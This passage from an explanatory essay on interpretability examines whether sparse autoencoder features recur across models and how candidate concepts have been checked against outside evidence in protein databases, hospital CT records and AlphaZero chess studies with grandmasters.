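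The evidence that lost features return is weaker than it first appears. In the SAE with 512 features, the best feature for words that begin with "a" was active on 96% of words that begin with "ab". That share fell to 24% with 2,048 features and rose to 95% with 131,072, as predicted. But the dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many features at a time as the largest. The broad feature had apparently been lost mainly because the limit on active features was too strict. Peng and colleagues also used labels to find the best feature at each size, so an interpreter couldn't repeat this test for a concept new to her.

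### Changing the texts

To test the second prediction, Peng and colleagues compared SAEs trained on five collections of text, such as one built from Wikipedia and one that excluded it. Between 26% and 59% of the features had a match in an SAE trained on a different collection. For principal component analysis, the figure was mostly 0% and never above 15%.

This comparison shows that similar texts don't make every method agree. It is less useful as a null control, because principal components can change a lot when the data change slightly and, unlike SAE features, aren't optimized for sparsity. An SAE trained on a random network would better test whether sparse methods agree even when the network has learned nothing. One of the five collections also contained the texts of the other four, which may have raised some of the figures.

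### Do different models agree?

All of these SAEs could reflect a quirk of the network they were trained on, so researchers have to compare networks to rule that out. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world, whether they learn from images or text.

Their main test gives pictures from Wikipedia to a vision model and the pictures' captions to a language model. For each picture, the researchers find the ten closest pictures in the vision model, and for its caption, the ten closest captions in the language model. They then count how many of the ten neighbours correspond. With 1,024 pairs, unrelated models would agree on about 1% of neighbours. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours agreed with those of the vision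 models.

Other measures compare all the similarities between inputs at once. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two reasons why these measures can give larger models higher scores even if the models have nothing in common. Larger models have more dimensions, which increases chance similarity when the number of inputs stays the same. They also have more layers, and researchers usually report the score for the most similar pair of layers, so having more pairs to choose from makes a high score more likely by chance.

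Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions many times and recording the scores. If $\tau$ is a score that shuffled data rarely exceed, the calibrated score is

$$\max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right)$$

Calibration reduces a raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.35 to 0.08. It also lowered the correlation between centered kernel alignment (CKA), a standard global measure, and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart those inputs are.

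Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) dispute the negative half of this conclusion in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They show that calibrating the best score over all layers can remove a real trend, and that with fixed layers, CKA still rises with the size of the language model after calibration. They also attribute a finding that agreement on neighbours collapses with many more pictures at least partly to the test becoming stricter, since the ten closest of 100,000 pictures are much more alike than the ten closest of 1,000. Agreement stayed nearly constant when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the number of pictures.

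Architecture is another possible source of agreement. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a study of language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, networks with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. Agreement between trained models therefore needs the same control as agreement between dictionaries.

### Translating between models

Researchers can also test whether one model's vectors can be translated into another's. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this for models that turn texts into vectors. Their method learns to map each model's vectors into a shared space without being given any text processed by both models. In two tests, the correct vector was the closest candidate to the translated one 99% and 95% of the time.

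An older matching method failed in both tests. In the second, its translations had an average cosine similarity of 0.85 with the correct vectors, close to the new method's 0.87, yet it almost never picked out the right text. This matters for every similarity score in this area, because vectors from one model can all be fairly similar to one another, and the average can then be high even when none of the individual matches is right.

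The new method's success is strong evidence that the models arrange texts in similar ways. But this evidence concerns whole vectors, and two models could agree on those without sharing any particular feature. Peng and colleagues compared individual features. Directions in two different spaces can't be compared, so they looked for pairs of features that were active on the same texts. About 11,000 (8%) of the 131,072 features in the largest Gemini SAE had a partner in the Nemotron SAE with a correlation of at least 0.7. At a threshold of 0.5, about 27,000 (21%) had one. Some of the shared features are surprisingly specific, such as one for species of milkvetch, a flowering plant.

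A shared milkvetch feature can't be a quirk of one network. But the two SAEs are not fully independent, because they were trained on the same texts, which came from the data used to fine-tune Nemotron.

### Natural latents

There is also a theoretical reason to expect agreement. John Wentworth and David Lorell consider two agents who make the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. They call a latent $\Lambda$ natural if it satisfies two conditions, which for two observations $X_1$ and $X_2$ are:

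- **Mediation.** For anyone who knows $\Lambda$, learning $X_1$ doesn't help to predict $X_2$.
- **Redundancy.** Either $X_1$ or $X_2$ alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$.

Suppose a coin lands heads either 30% or 70% of the time, and we observe two batches of 1,000 tosses. We can infer the bias almost with certainty from either batch alone. Once we know the bias, the first batch doesn't help us predict the second. The bias is therefore at least approximately a natural latent.

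The theorem is that if one agent's latent $\Lambda_A$ mediates and the other's latent $\Lambda_B$ is redundant, then $\Lambda_A$ determines $\Lambda_B$. The exact version has a short proof. By redundancy, there are functions such that

$$\Lambda_B = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

With $\Lambda_A$ fixed, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent by mediation, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are too. But these are always equal, and independent quantities can always be equal only if they are constant. So $\Lambda_A$ determines $\Lambda_B$. If both latents are natural, each determines the other, and the agents have the same concept under different names. Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version for conditions that hold only approximately.

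Many concepts don't meet these conditions. A detail that appears in one sentence of a book isn't redundant, because it can't be inferred from the other pages. The language of an Arabic cookbook is redundant, because any page reveals it, but it doesn't mediate, because the pages also have cooking in common. In that case, the theorem implies that an agent whose latent captures everything the pages share must have the information that the book is in Arabic, but the agent may not have a separate variable for it.

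Real networks also don't make exactly the same predictions, especially when one processes images and the other text. Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only that some function translates between the latents, and that function could be as complicated as the lookup tables that align any algorithm with any network. The theorem gives us reason to expect that two models share information, but not that an SAE will find that information as a direction in both.

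### What is a shared feature about?

The networks trained on identical records of rooms and factory shifts would agree on every feature, even if one represents rooms and the other represents shifts. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) similarly objects that the Platonic Representation Hypothesis has no criterion for what a representation is about. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models align but sees no reason to infer that they are approaching an underlying truth. The argument for that inference assumes that each kind of data preserves everything about the events behind it. Huh and colleagues themselves point out that touch could convey the shapes in a scene but not the colours. A model trained only on touch would then have no feature for red, but that is no reason to doubt that a vision model has one.

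Models can also agree because they were trained on the same odd text. One of Peng and colleagues' Gemini features responds to a sentence on American food labels explaining that the percentages assume a diet of 2,000 calories a day. Any model trained on enough web pages might learn a feature for this sentence. An interpreter who found the feature in five models would be right that the agreement wasn't an accident, but could still be wrong to label the feature "nutrition".

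Comparing descriptions doesn't solve this problem. Song and colleagues found that dictionaries with more similar directions also received more similar explanations. But if the same language model explains both dictionaries, it can give matching features the same wrong name. For example, suppose two hiring models learned from applications in which most employment gaps were maternity leave. Both could have a feature for maternity leave that the language model describes as "gap in employment".

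## How has a concept new to the interpreter been confirmed?

An interpreter can be wrong about what a feature responds to, no matter how many models share it. To check, researchers have used evidence from outside the models, including a second database, patients' later diagnoses, and how well people solve new problems after studying the concept. These tests often succeed, but they don't always confirm that the feature matches the concept.

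### SAEs for known and unknown concepts

In a 2025 position paper, Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are poor tools for acting on known concepts but powerful tools for discovering unknown ones. A concept counts as known if the user has to specify it before she starts, as when she wants to find every text that mentions dogs. It is unknown if she wants the method to supply it, as when she asks what makes people click on a headline.

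Kantamneni and others tested classifiers on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used SAE features did no better than those that used Gemma-2-9B's activations directly, even when examples were scarce or some labels were wrong. In AxBench, a benchmark covering 500 concepts, four simpler methods detected the concepts better than an SAE did. Prompting and fine-tuning also beat the SAE at making a model write about a chosen concept.

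Peng and colleagues think these failures are unsurprising. An SAE computes its features from the activation, so the features can't contain more information than the activation does. And someone who wants a chatbot to mention the Golden Gate Bridge can simply ask it to.

Lindsey and others used a method closely related to SAEs to study how a language model adds 36 and 59. One active feature stood for sums of roughly 40 and 50 and another for a final digit of 5, which together give 95. Few people would have thought to train a probe for the first feature. Another team compared two sizes of the language model OLMo 2 and found that the larger one was better at predicting archaic spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would".

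Peng and colleagues also argue that unreliable features can still be useful for discovery. If a feature is active on only half of the headlines about protests, a detector built on it misses the other half. But a researcher who only uses the feature to suggest a hypothesis can then count the clicks on headlines about protests, and will soon notice if the hypothesis is wrong.

Critics accept part of this. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* in 2025, before the position paper. They trained classifiers to recognise harmful requests to a chatbot, including requests disguised with jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to comply). A classifier that used only a few SAE features was nearly perfect on familiar data but worse on new jailbreaks, while an ordinary linear probe did well on both. The researchers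 had expected the SAE classifier to handle new jailbreaks better, because it would have less opportunity to learn irrelevant details.

SAE features did make it easy for the team to discover that the harmful and harmless requests, which came from different data sets, differed in formatting, for example in whether they ended with a bracket. But Smith and colleagues think they could plausibly have found this problem without SAEs, given more time. In the discussion below the post, a member of the team says it is still unclear whether SAEs produce better hypotheses than methods that don't look inside the model. Sam Marks, who also works on interpretability, mentions an auditing exercise in which searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to SAEs.

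Marks questions the negative half of the argument too. He expects that even a perfect dictionary might not produce classifiers that generalise much better than ordinary probes, so their failure says little about the dictionary. He also attributes only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability to problems that nobody anticipated. He sees more value in cases where someone knows which concept is causing trouble but has no data that isolate it. For example, a model that guesses people's professions from their biographies may rely on gender. A researcher can switch off the features that seem to be about gender without having a single label for it. Here an SAE acts on a known concept, which doesn't fit the division. (A simple method that deletes gendered words also did well on this task, which Marks concedes makes the result less impressive.)

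Peng and colleagues have since softened their position slightly. In the abstract of a later version, for a 2026 conference, they no longer claim that the distinction "cleanly" separates the negative results from the positive ones, and they no longer advise against using SAEs on known concepts in the title.

### What has been discovered?

The concepts that an SAE found in news headlines include cats, climate change and the film industry. The researchers wanted to know which concepts predict how many people click, so they discovered something new about familiar concepts. Because Peng and colleagues identify a concept with a description in ordinary language, somebody can already put every concept they discover into words.

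Before any outside check, the interpreter has only a feature and a description written by a language model, and even meaningless features can get descriptions that score well. A successful outside test can then support any of three claims:

- The feature, or its description, predicts something real.
- People can learn the concept and apply it to new cases.
- The model itself represents this concept and uses it.

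Suppose a feature in a hiring model predicts which employees will resign within a year, and an interpreter calls it "ambition". The prediction might hold in ten companies even if the feature actually tracks commuting distance. Managers might also learn to notice long commutes, whether or not the model uses them in its decisions.

### Headlines and speeches

In 2025, Movva and others trained an SAE on vectors that represent whole texts. They selected the features that best predicted an outcome, such as how many readers a headline attracted or which party a speaker in the US Congress belonged to, and had a language model describe them. They treated each description as a hypothesis, such as "headlines that mention protests attract more readers", and tested it on texts they had held back.

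According to Peng and colleagues, the method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than alternatives such as prompting a language model, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. The same five people wrote both papers, so this is the inventors' own summary.

Held-out texts are a good safeguard against coincidences, since some of several thousand features will always seem to predict something. But they test only the description of a feature. To check the hypothesis about protests, someone marks every new headline that mentions a protest and compares the numbers of readers, without using the SAE. If the feature was really active only for street marches, the broader hypothesis could still be true, and the test would confirm it. This hardly matters to a journalist, but the result is nearly irrelevant to an interpreter who wants to know what the feature means.

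### Missing protein annotations

Simon and Zou's protein features can be tested directly. If a feature matches an annotation almost everywhere but is also active in a protein without that annotation, either the activation is a false positive or the database is incomplete. Their Nudix feature was active in one such protein, and a second database listed the Nudix motif there.

This test could have failed, so it counts in favour of the feature. But databases like InterPro recognise motifs mainly by comparing sequences, so the agreement is between two methods of reading the same sequence. A laboratory could measure whether the protein breaks down the molecules that Nudix enzymes usually break down. We also can't tell from one example how often such proposals are right. To find out, someone would have to collect and check, say, 50 mismatches.

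The Nudix box was already a known concept, and only its presence in this protein was new to Swiss-Prot. The method needs a known concept because the interpreter can notice an exception only if the feature matches an existing annotation nearly everywhere else. Most of the features matched no annotation, and if some of these represent something biologists have never described, the interpreter has no near match to start from.

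### Disease markers in hospital records

Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Glyph*, looked for early signs of disease in data from 41,628 patients who had had abdominal CT scans. Three existing models turned the scans, the radiologists' written reports and the patients' laboratory results into vectors. SAEs then learned 4,285 features from these vectors. For every feature and each of 141 diseases, the researchers fitted the equation

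$$\log\frac{P(Y=1)}{1-P(Y=1)} = \alpha + \beta c$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the patient first received the diagnosis between one and four years after the scan, and $c$ is the strength of the feature in standard deviations. The number $e^\beta$ is the odds ratio. If it is 2, the odds of the disease double for each standard deviation.

This required 604,185 tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about 30,000 of them would look significant by chance, so Holland and colleagues divided the threshold by the number of tests. They found 4,463 associations with increased risk, involving 397 features. They then applied the same features, unchanged, to other patients:

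| Patients | Associations that held up |
|---|---|
| 3,667 from the same hospital | 69.3% |
| 17,224 from a community hospital | 74.3% |
| 6,085 from four Mayo Clinic hospitals (scans and reports only) | 54.7% |

The SAE features predict later disease and add information to what doctors already measure. For 21 of the diseases, an AI agent searched 342,647 publications for risk markers, and the researchers reconstructed 411 of the markers in their own data. A model based on these markers had an average AUC of 0.749, which is the probability that it ranks a patient who later develops the disease above one who doesn't. Adding ten SAE features per disease raised the average to 0.774, though there was no gain for dementia. The researchers could only approximate some of the published markers, which may have inflated the gain from the features.

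None of this requires a feature to match a single concept. Suppose a feature is an even mixture of liver scarring and fluid in the abdomen. Both are common in patients with liver disease, so the mixture would predict liver disease in every hospital. Holland and colleagues address part of this problem by adjusting each association for age, sex, race, weight, smoking, drinking and up to ten other features. Only 1,198 of the 4,463 associations (26.8%) survived this adjustment at the original hospital. The feature for fluid in the abdomen lost 54 of its 68 associations, probably because fluid is a sign of many serious illnesses. The adjustment left out any feature too closely correlated with the one under test, and the researchers acknowledge that the results depended on the cutoff they chose.

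#### Features that the reports don't explain

A language model described each of the 397 features by comparing the reports or laboratory results of 20 cases that strongly activated the feature with those of 20 that didn't. A feature counted as interpretable if the model could then use the description to sort new cases with at least 75% accuracy. This threshold is fairly low, since a description that fits only half of the activating cases can reach it.

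By this measure, 88.6% of the features from reports were interpretable, but only 52.5% of those from scans. The test for scans relied on what radiologists had written, so it couldn't detect a pattern that they don't usually mention. Holland and colleagues say that many of the remaining features made sense to radiologists who looked at the images, but they give no count. Their example is I76, a feature that predicts sepsis. Radiologists saw that it was active in patients whose bowels were severely distended and full of fluid. They recognised the pattern immediately, even though it was missing from the reports.

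Another feature, I87, is a better candidate for a new concept. It predicted 96 of the 141 diseases, more than any other feature. In the three groups of test patients, 91, 93 and 73 of these associations held. After adjustment, 52 still held at the original hospital, and they covered every group of diseases. Holland and colleagues then masked parts of 15 scans and found that the feature depended most on the spleen, the liver, the first part of the intestine and the veins that carry blood to the liver. The feature is common in people who have had their gallbladder removed, but this didn't explain its predictions. The researchers suggest that the model may have learned to recognise a sign of illness that nobody has described.

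I87 could also combine several familiar signs that the SAE failed to separate. Holland and colleagues needed a combination of findings to describe some of their other features, and they can't tell whether this comes from the SAE, the underlying model or the patients. Masking part of a scan changes the model's input, so it shows where the feature gets its information but not what the model does with it.

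The concepts may not be strictly unlabelled either. The scan model learned from images paired with reports and diagnosis codes, which label many of the conditions its features might represent.

All the data were retrospective, so the patients' later diagnoses already existed when the study began. Some patients may already have had the disease, undetected, when they were scanned. The researchers also treated repeated scans of the same patient as independent, which tends to make results look more certain than they are. They say stronger validation would require a prospective study, in which doctors fix the diagnostic criteria in advance and then follow the patients.

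### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

A feature can predict disease without anyone understanding it. In the preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) found concepts in AlphaZero and tested whether people could learn them. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that another player must be able to acquire and use.

To find candidates, they looked at positions where two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. In each position, AlphaZero calculates many possible continuations and picks one. Write $z_t^+$ for the network's activation $t$ moves into the continuation it prefers, and $z_t^-$ for the activation at the same point in a worse one. The researchers looked for the direction $v$ that solves

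$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that } v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \text{ for every } t$$

In words, the concept should be at least as strong throughout the preferred continuation as in the worse one, and $v$ should use as few neurons as possible. A vector of zeros satisfies these conditions as stated, so the computation must also require some margin. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

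Schut and colleagues first checked this type of search on labelled concepts. For simple concepts, the presence of particular pieces, the conditions held on 99% of new examples. For the more complicated concepts that the chess program Stockfish uses to evaluate positions, they held on 76%, compared with about half for a random direction.

#### Two filters

Many candidates applied to just one position or were already familiar, so the researchers filtered them twice. The first filter tested whether each concept could be taught to a student, an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20% of the positions that illustrate the concept. The researchers trained the student to imitate the final version on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. To measure how much imitating a stronger player helps in general, they trained other students on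 random positions from AlphaZero's games, and these improved much less. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

The second filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues collected 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games, and ran both sets through the network. In one late layer, the activations for AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for the human games. The positions themselves were about equally varied. For each candidate $v$, the researchers calculated

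$$\min_{\beta}\Big\|v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i u_i^{h}\Big\|^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Big\|v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma_i u_i^{a}\Big\|^2$$

where the $u_i^h$ are directions from human games and the $u_i^a$ are directions from AlphaZero's. The first term is the error left after rebuilding $v$ from the human directions, and the second is the error with AlphaZero's. They kept a candidate only if the difference was positive for every $k$ they tried. This removed another 27.1%, so out of 1,000 original candidates, 17 or 18 would be left.

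The score measures whether a direction is typical of human games, which isn't quite the same as whether people know the concept. A grandmaster may understand an idea but rarely reach a position where it applies. The candidates also came from continuations that AlphaZero had calculated, which may have made them fit AlphaZero's games slightly better from the start.

#### What the grandmasters learned

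The four grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in some of those positions, and then tried new positions. They chose AlphaZero's moves more often afterwards, and their comments suggested that they understood the plans.

This is good evidence that people can learn something from these directions, but it's less clear what they learned. The student networks had a comparison group that studied random positions. The four players were only compared before and after, so any improvement could come from learning one concept or from getting used to AlphaZero's style. AlphaZero's own moves also served as the correct answers. Agreeing more often with a much stronger player probably helps, but it doesn't show that the players would win more games.

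It also doesn't follow that the grandmasters acquired the concept that AlphaZero represents. They saw example positions and worked out for themselves what these had in common. A player who concludes "regroup before attacking" and one who concludes "use the whole board" might find the same moves in most test positions. Schut and colleagues tested whether AlphaZero uses directions of this kind. When they strengthened the direction for a labelled concept, AlphaZero's moves reflected that concept more. This test is harder to run for an unlabelled concept, because someone first has to decide which moves would reflect it more.

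According to Schut and colleagues, many of the new concepts combine familiar chess ideas in ways that go against the usual principles. They suspect that people learn early which ideas suit which positions and stop considering the others, whereas AlphaZero never acquired these habits.

### Concepts without a word

The grandmasters could learn a concept without having a word for it, but an auditor needs one to write a report. The nearest existing word can be misleading. A commenter on Smith and colleagues' post imagines that a model represents "schmarmful intent", which has a correlation of 0.98 with harmful intent but isn't identical. A feature could track schmarmful intent perfectly, and a test with human labels would still count every difference between schmarmful and harmful intent as an error. The commenter compares this to a general whose foreign troops fight for "schmonor" instead of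 honour, and who has to learn what schmonor is to predict what they will do.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose that people and models should share new words for such concepts. A useful word would be general enough to apply in many situations but precise enough to have a definite meaning. They demonstrated this by adding new words to a language model's vocabulary and training only the vectors for those words. One word made the model write answers of a requested length, and another made its answers more varied.

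Both of these were human concepts that a model learned. An interpreter needs the reverse, where people learn a word for a model's concept, and this is harder. The label I87 is already a new word, and radiologists can use it to find similar scans, but they still don't know what they are looking at. A new word has one clear advantage over "harmful" or "sentiment", because nobody will assume they already know what it means. To find out whether people have learned it, one could show them new inputs, ask whether the word applies, and compare their answers with the feature's activity. This would test the feature as well as the people, and the chess study didn't include such a test.

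### Could people understand every concept?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, conjecture that people can understand the algorithms of any network that generalises. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless it is true. Understanding in their sense requires a faithful explanation, one that matches the network's activations at each layer as well as predicting its output. Neither the grandmasters' success nor the predictions of disease would be enough to show that.

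The world has regularities, and data sampled from it inherit them. A network can do well on new inputs only if it has picked up some of these regularities. Anything regular has a description shorter than a list of all the cases, and finding a shorter description is closely related to understanding. Scientists have already understood many of the world's regularities, so they might also understand those that a network finds first. The chess study offers some support for this optimism, because AlphaZero learned from self-play, without any human games, and people could still learn from it.

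There are several reasons to doubt the conjecture. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a compressed file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. Similarly, a network's algorithm could be far shorter than its training data and still be much too long for a person to follow. They also accept that networks sometimes memorise answers or rely on a collection of crude rules, and the conjecture doesn't guarantee that people can understand these. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues studied tiny networks that multiply rearrangements of five objects. They had every correct answer available, but claimed to understand only about half of the networks.

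The chess evidence is also weaker than it looks, because the researchers selected the concepts for being teachable. They never showed a grandmaster the 97.6% that failed the first filter. Many of those were probably useless outside a single position, but some may have been real concepts that a short lesson can't convey. Schut and colleagues also chose students who were among the best players in the world, partly because the concepts might lie just within their reach. If only a few champions can learn a concept, then some people can understand it, but most of those who have to rely on the model can't.

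The conjecture would gain support if radiologists eventually described what I87 responds to, but it is hard to see what would refute it. If they still can't describe it in ten years, an optimist can reply that they need more time, or that the SAE mixed several concepts together in I87.
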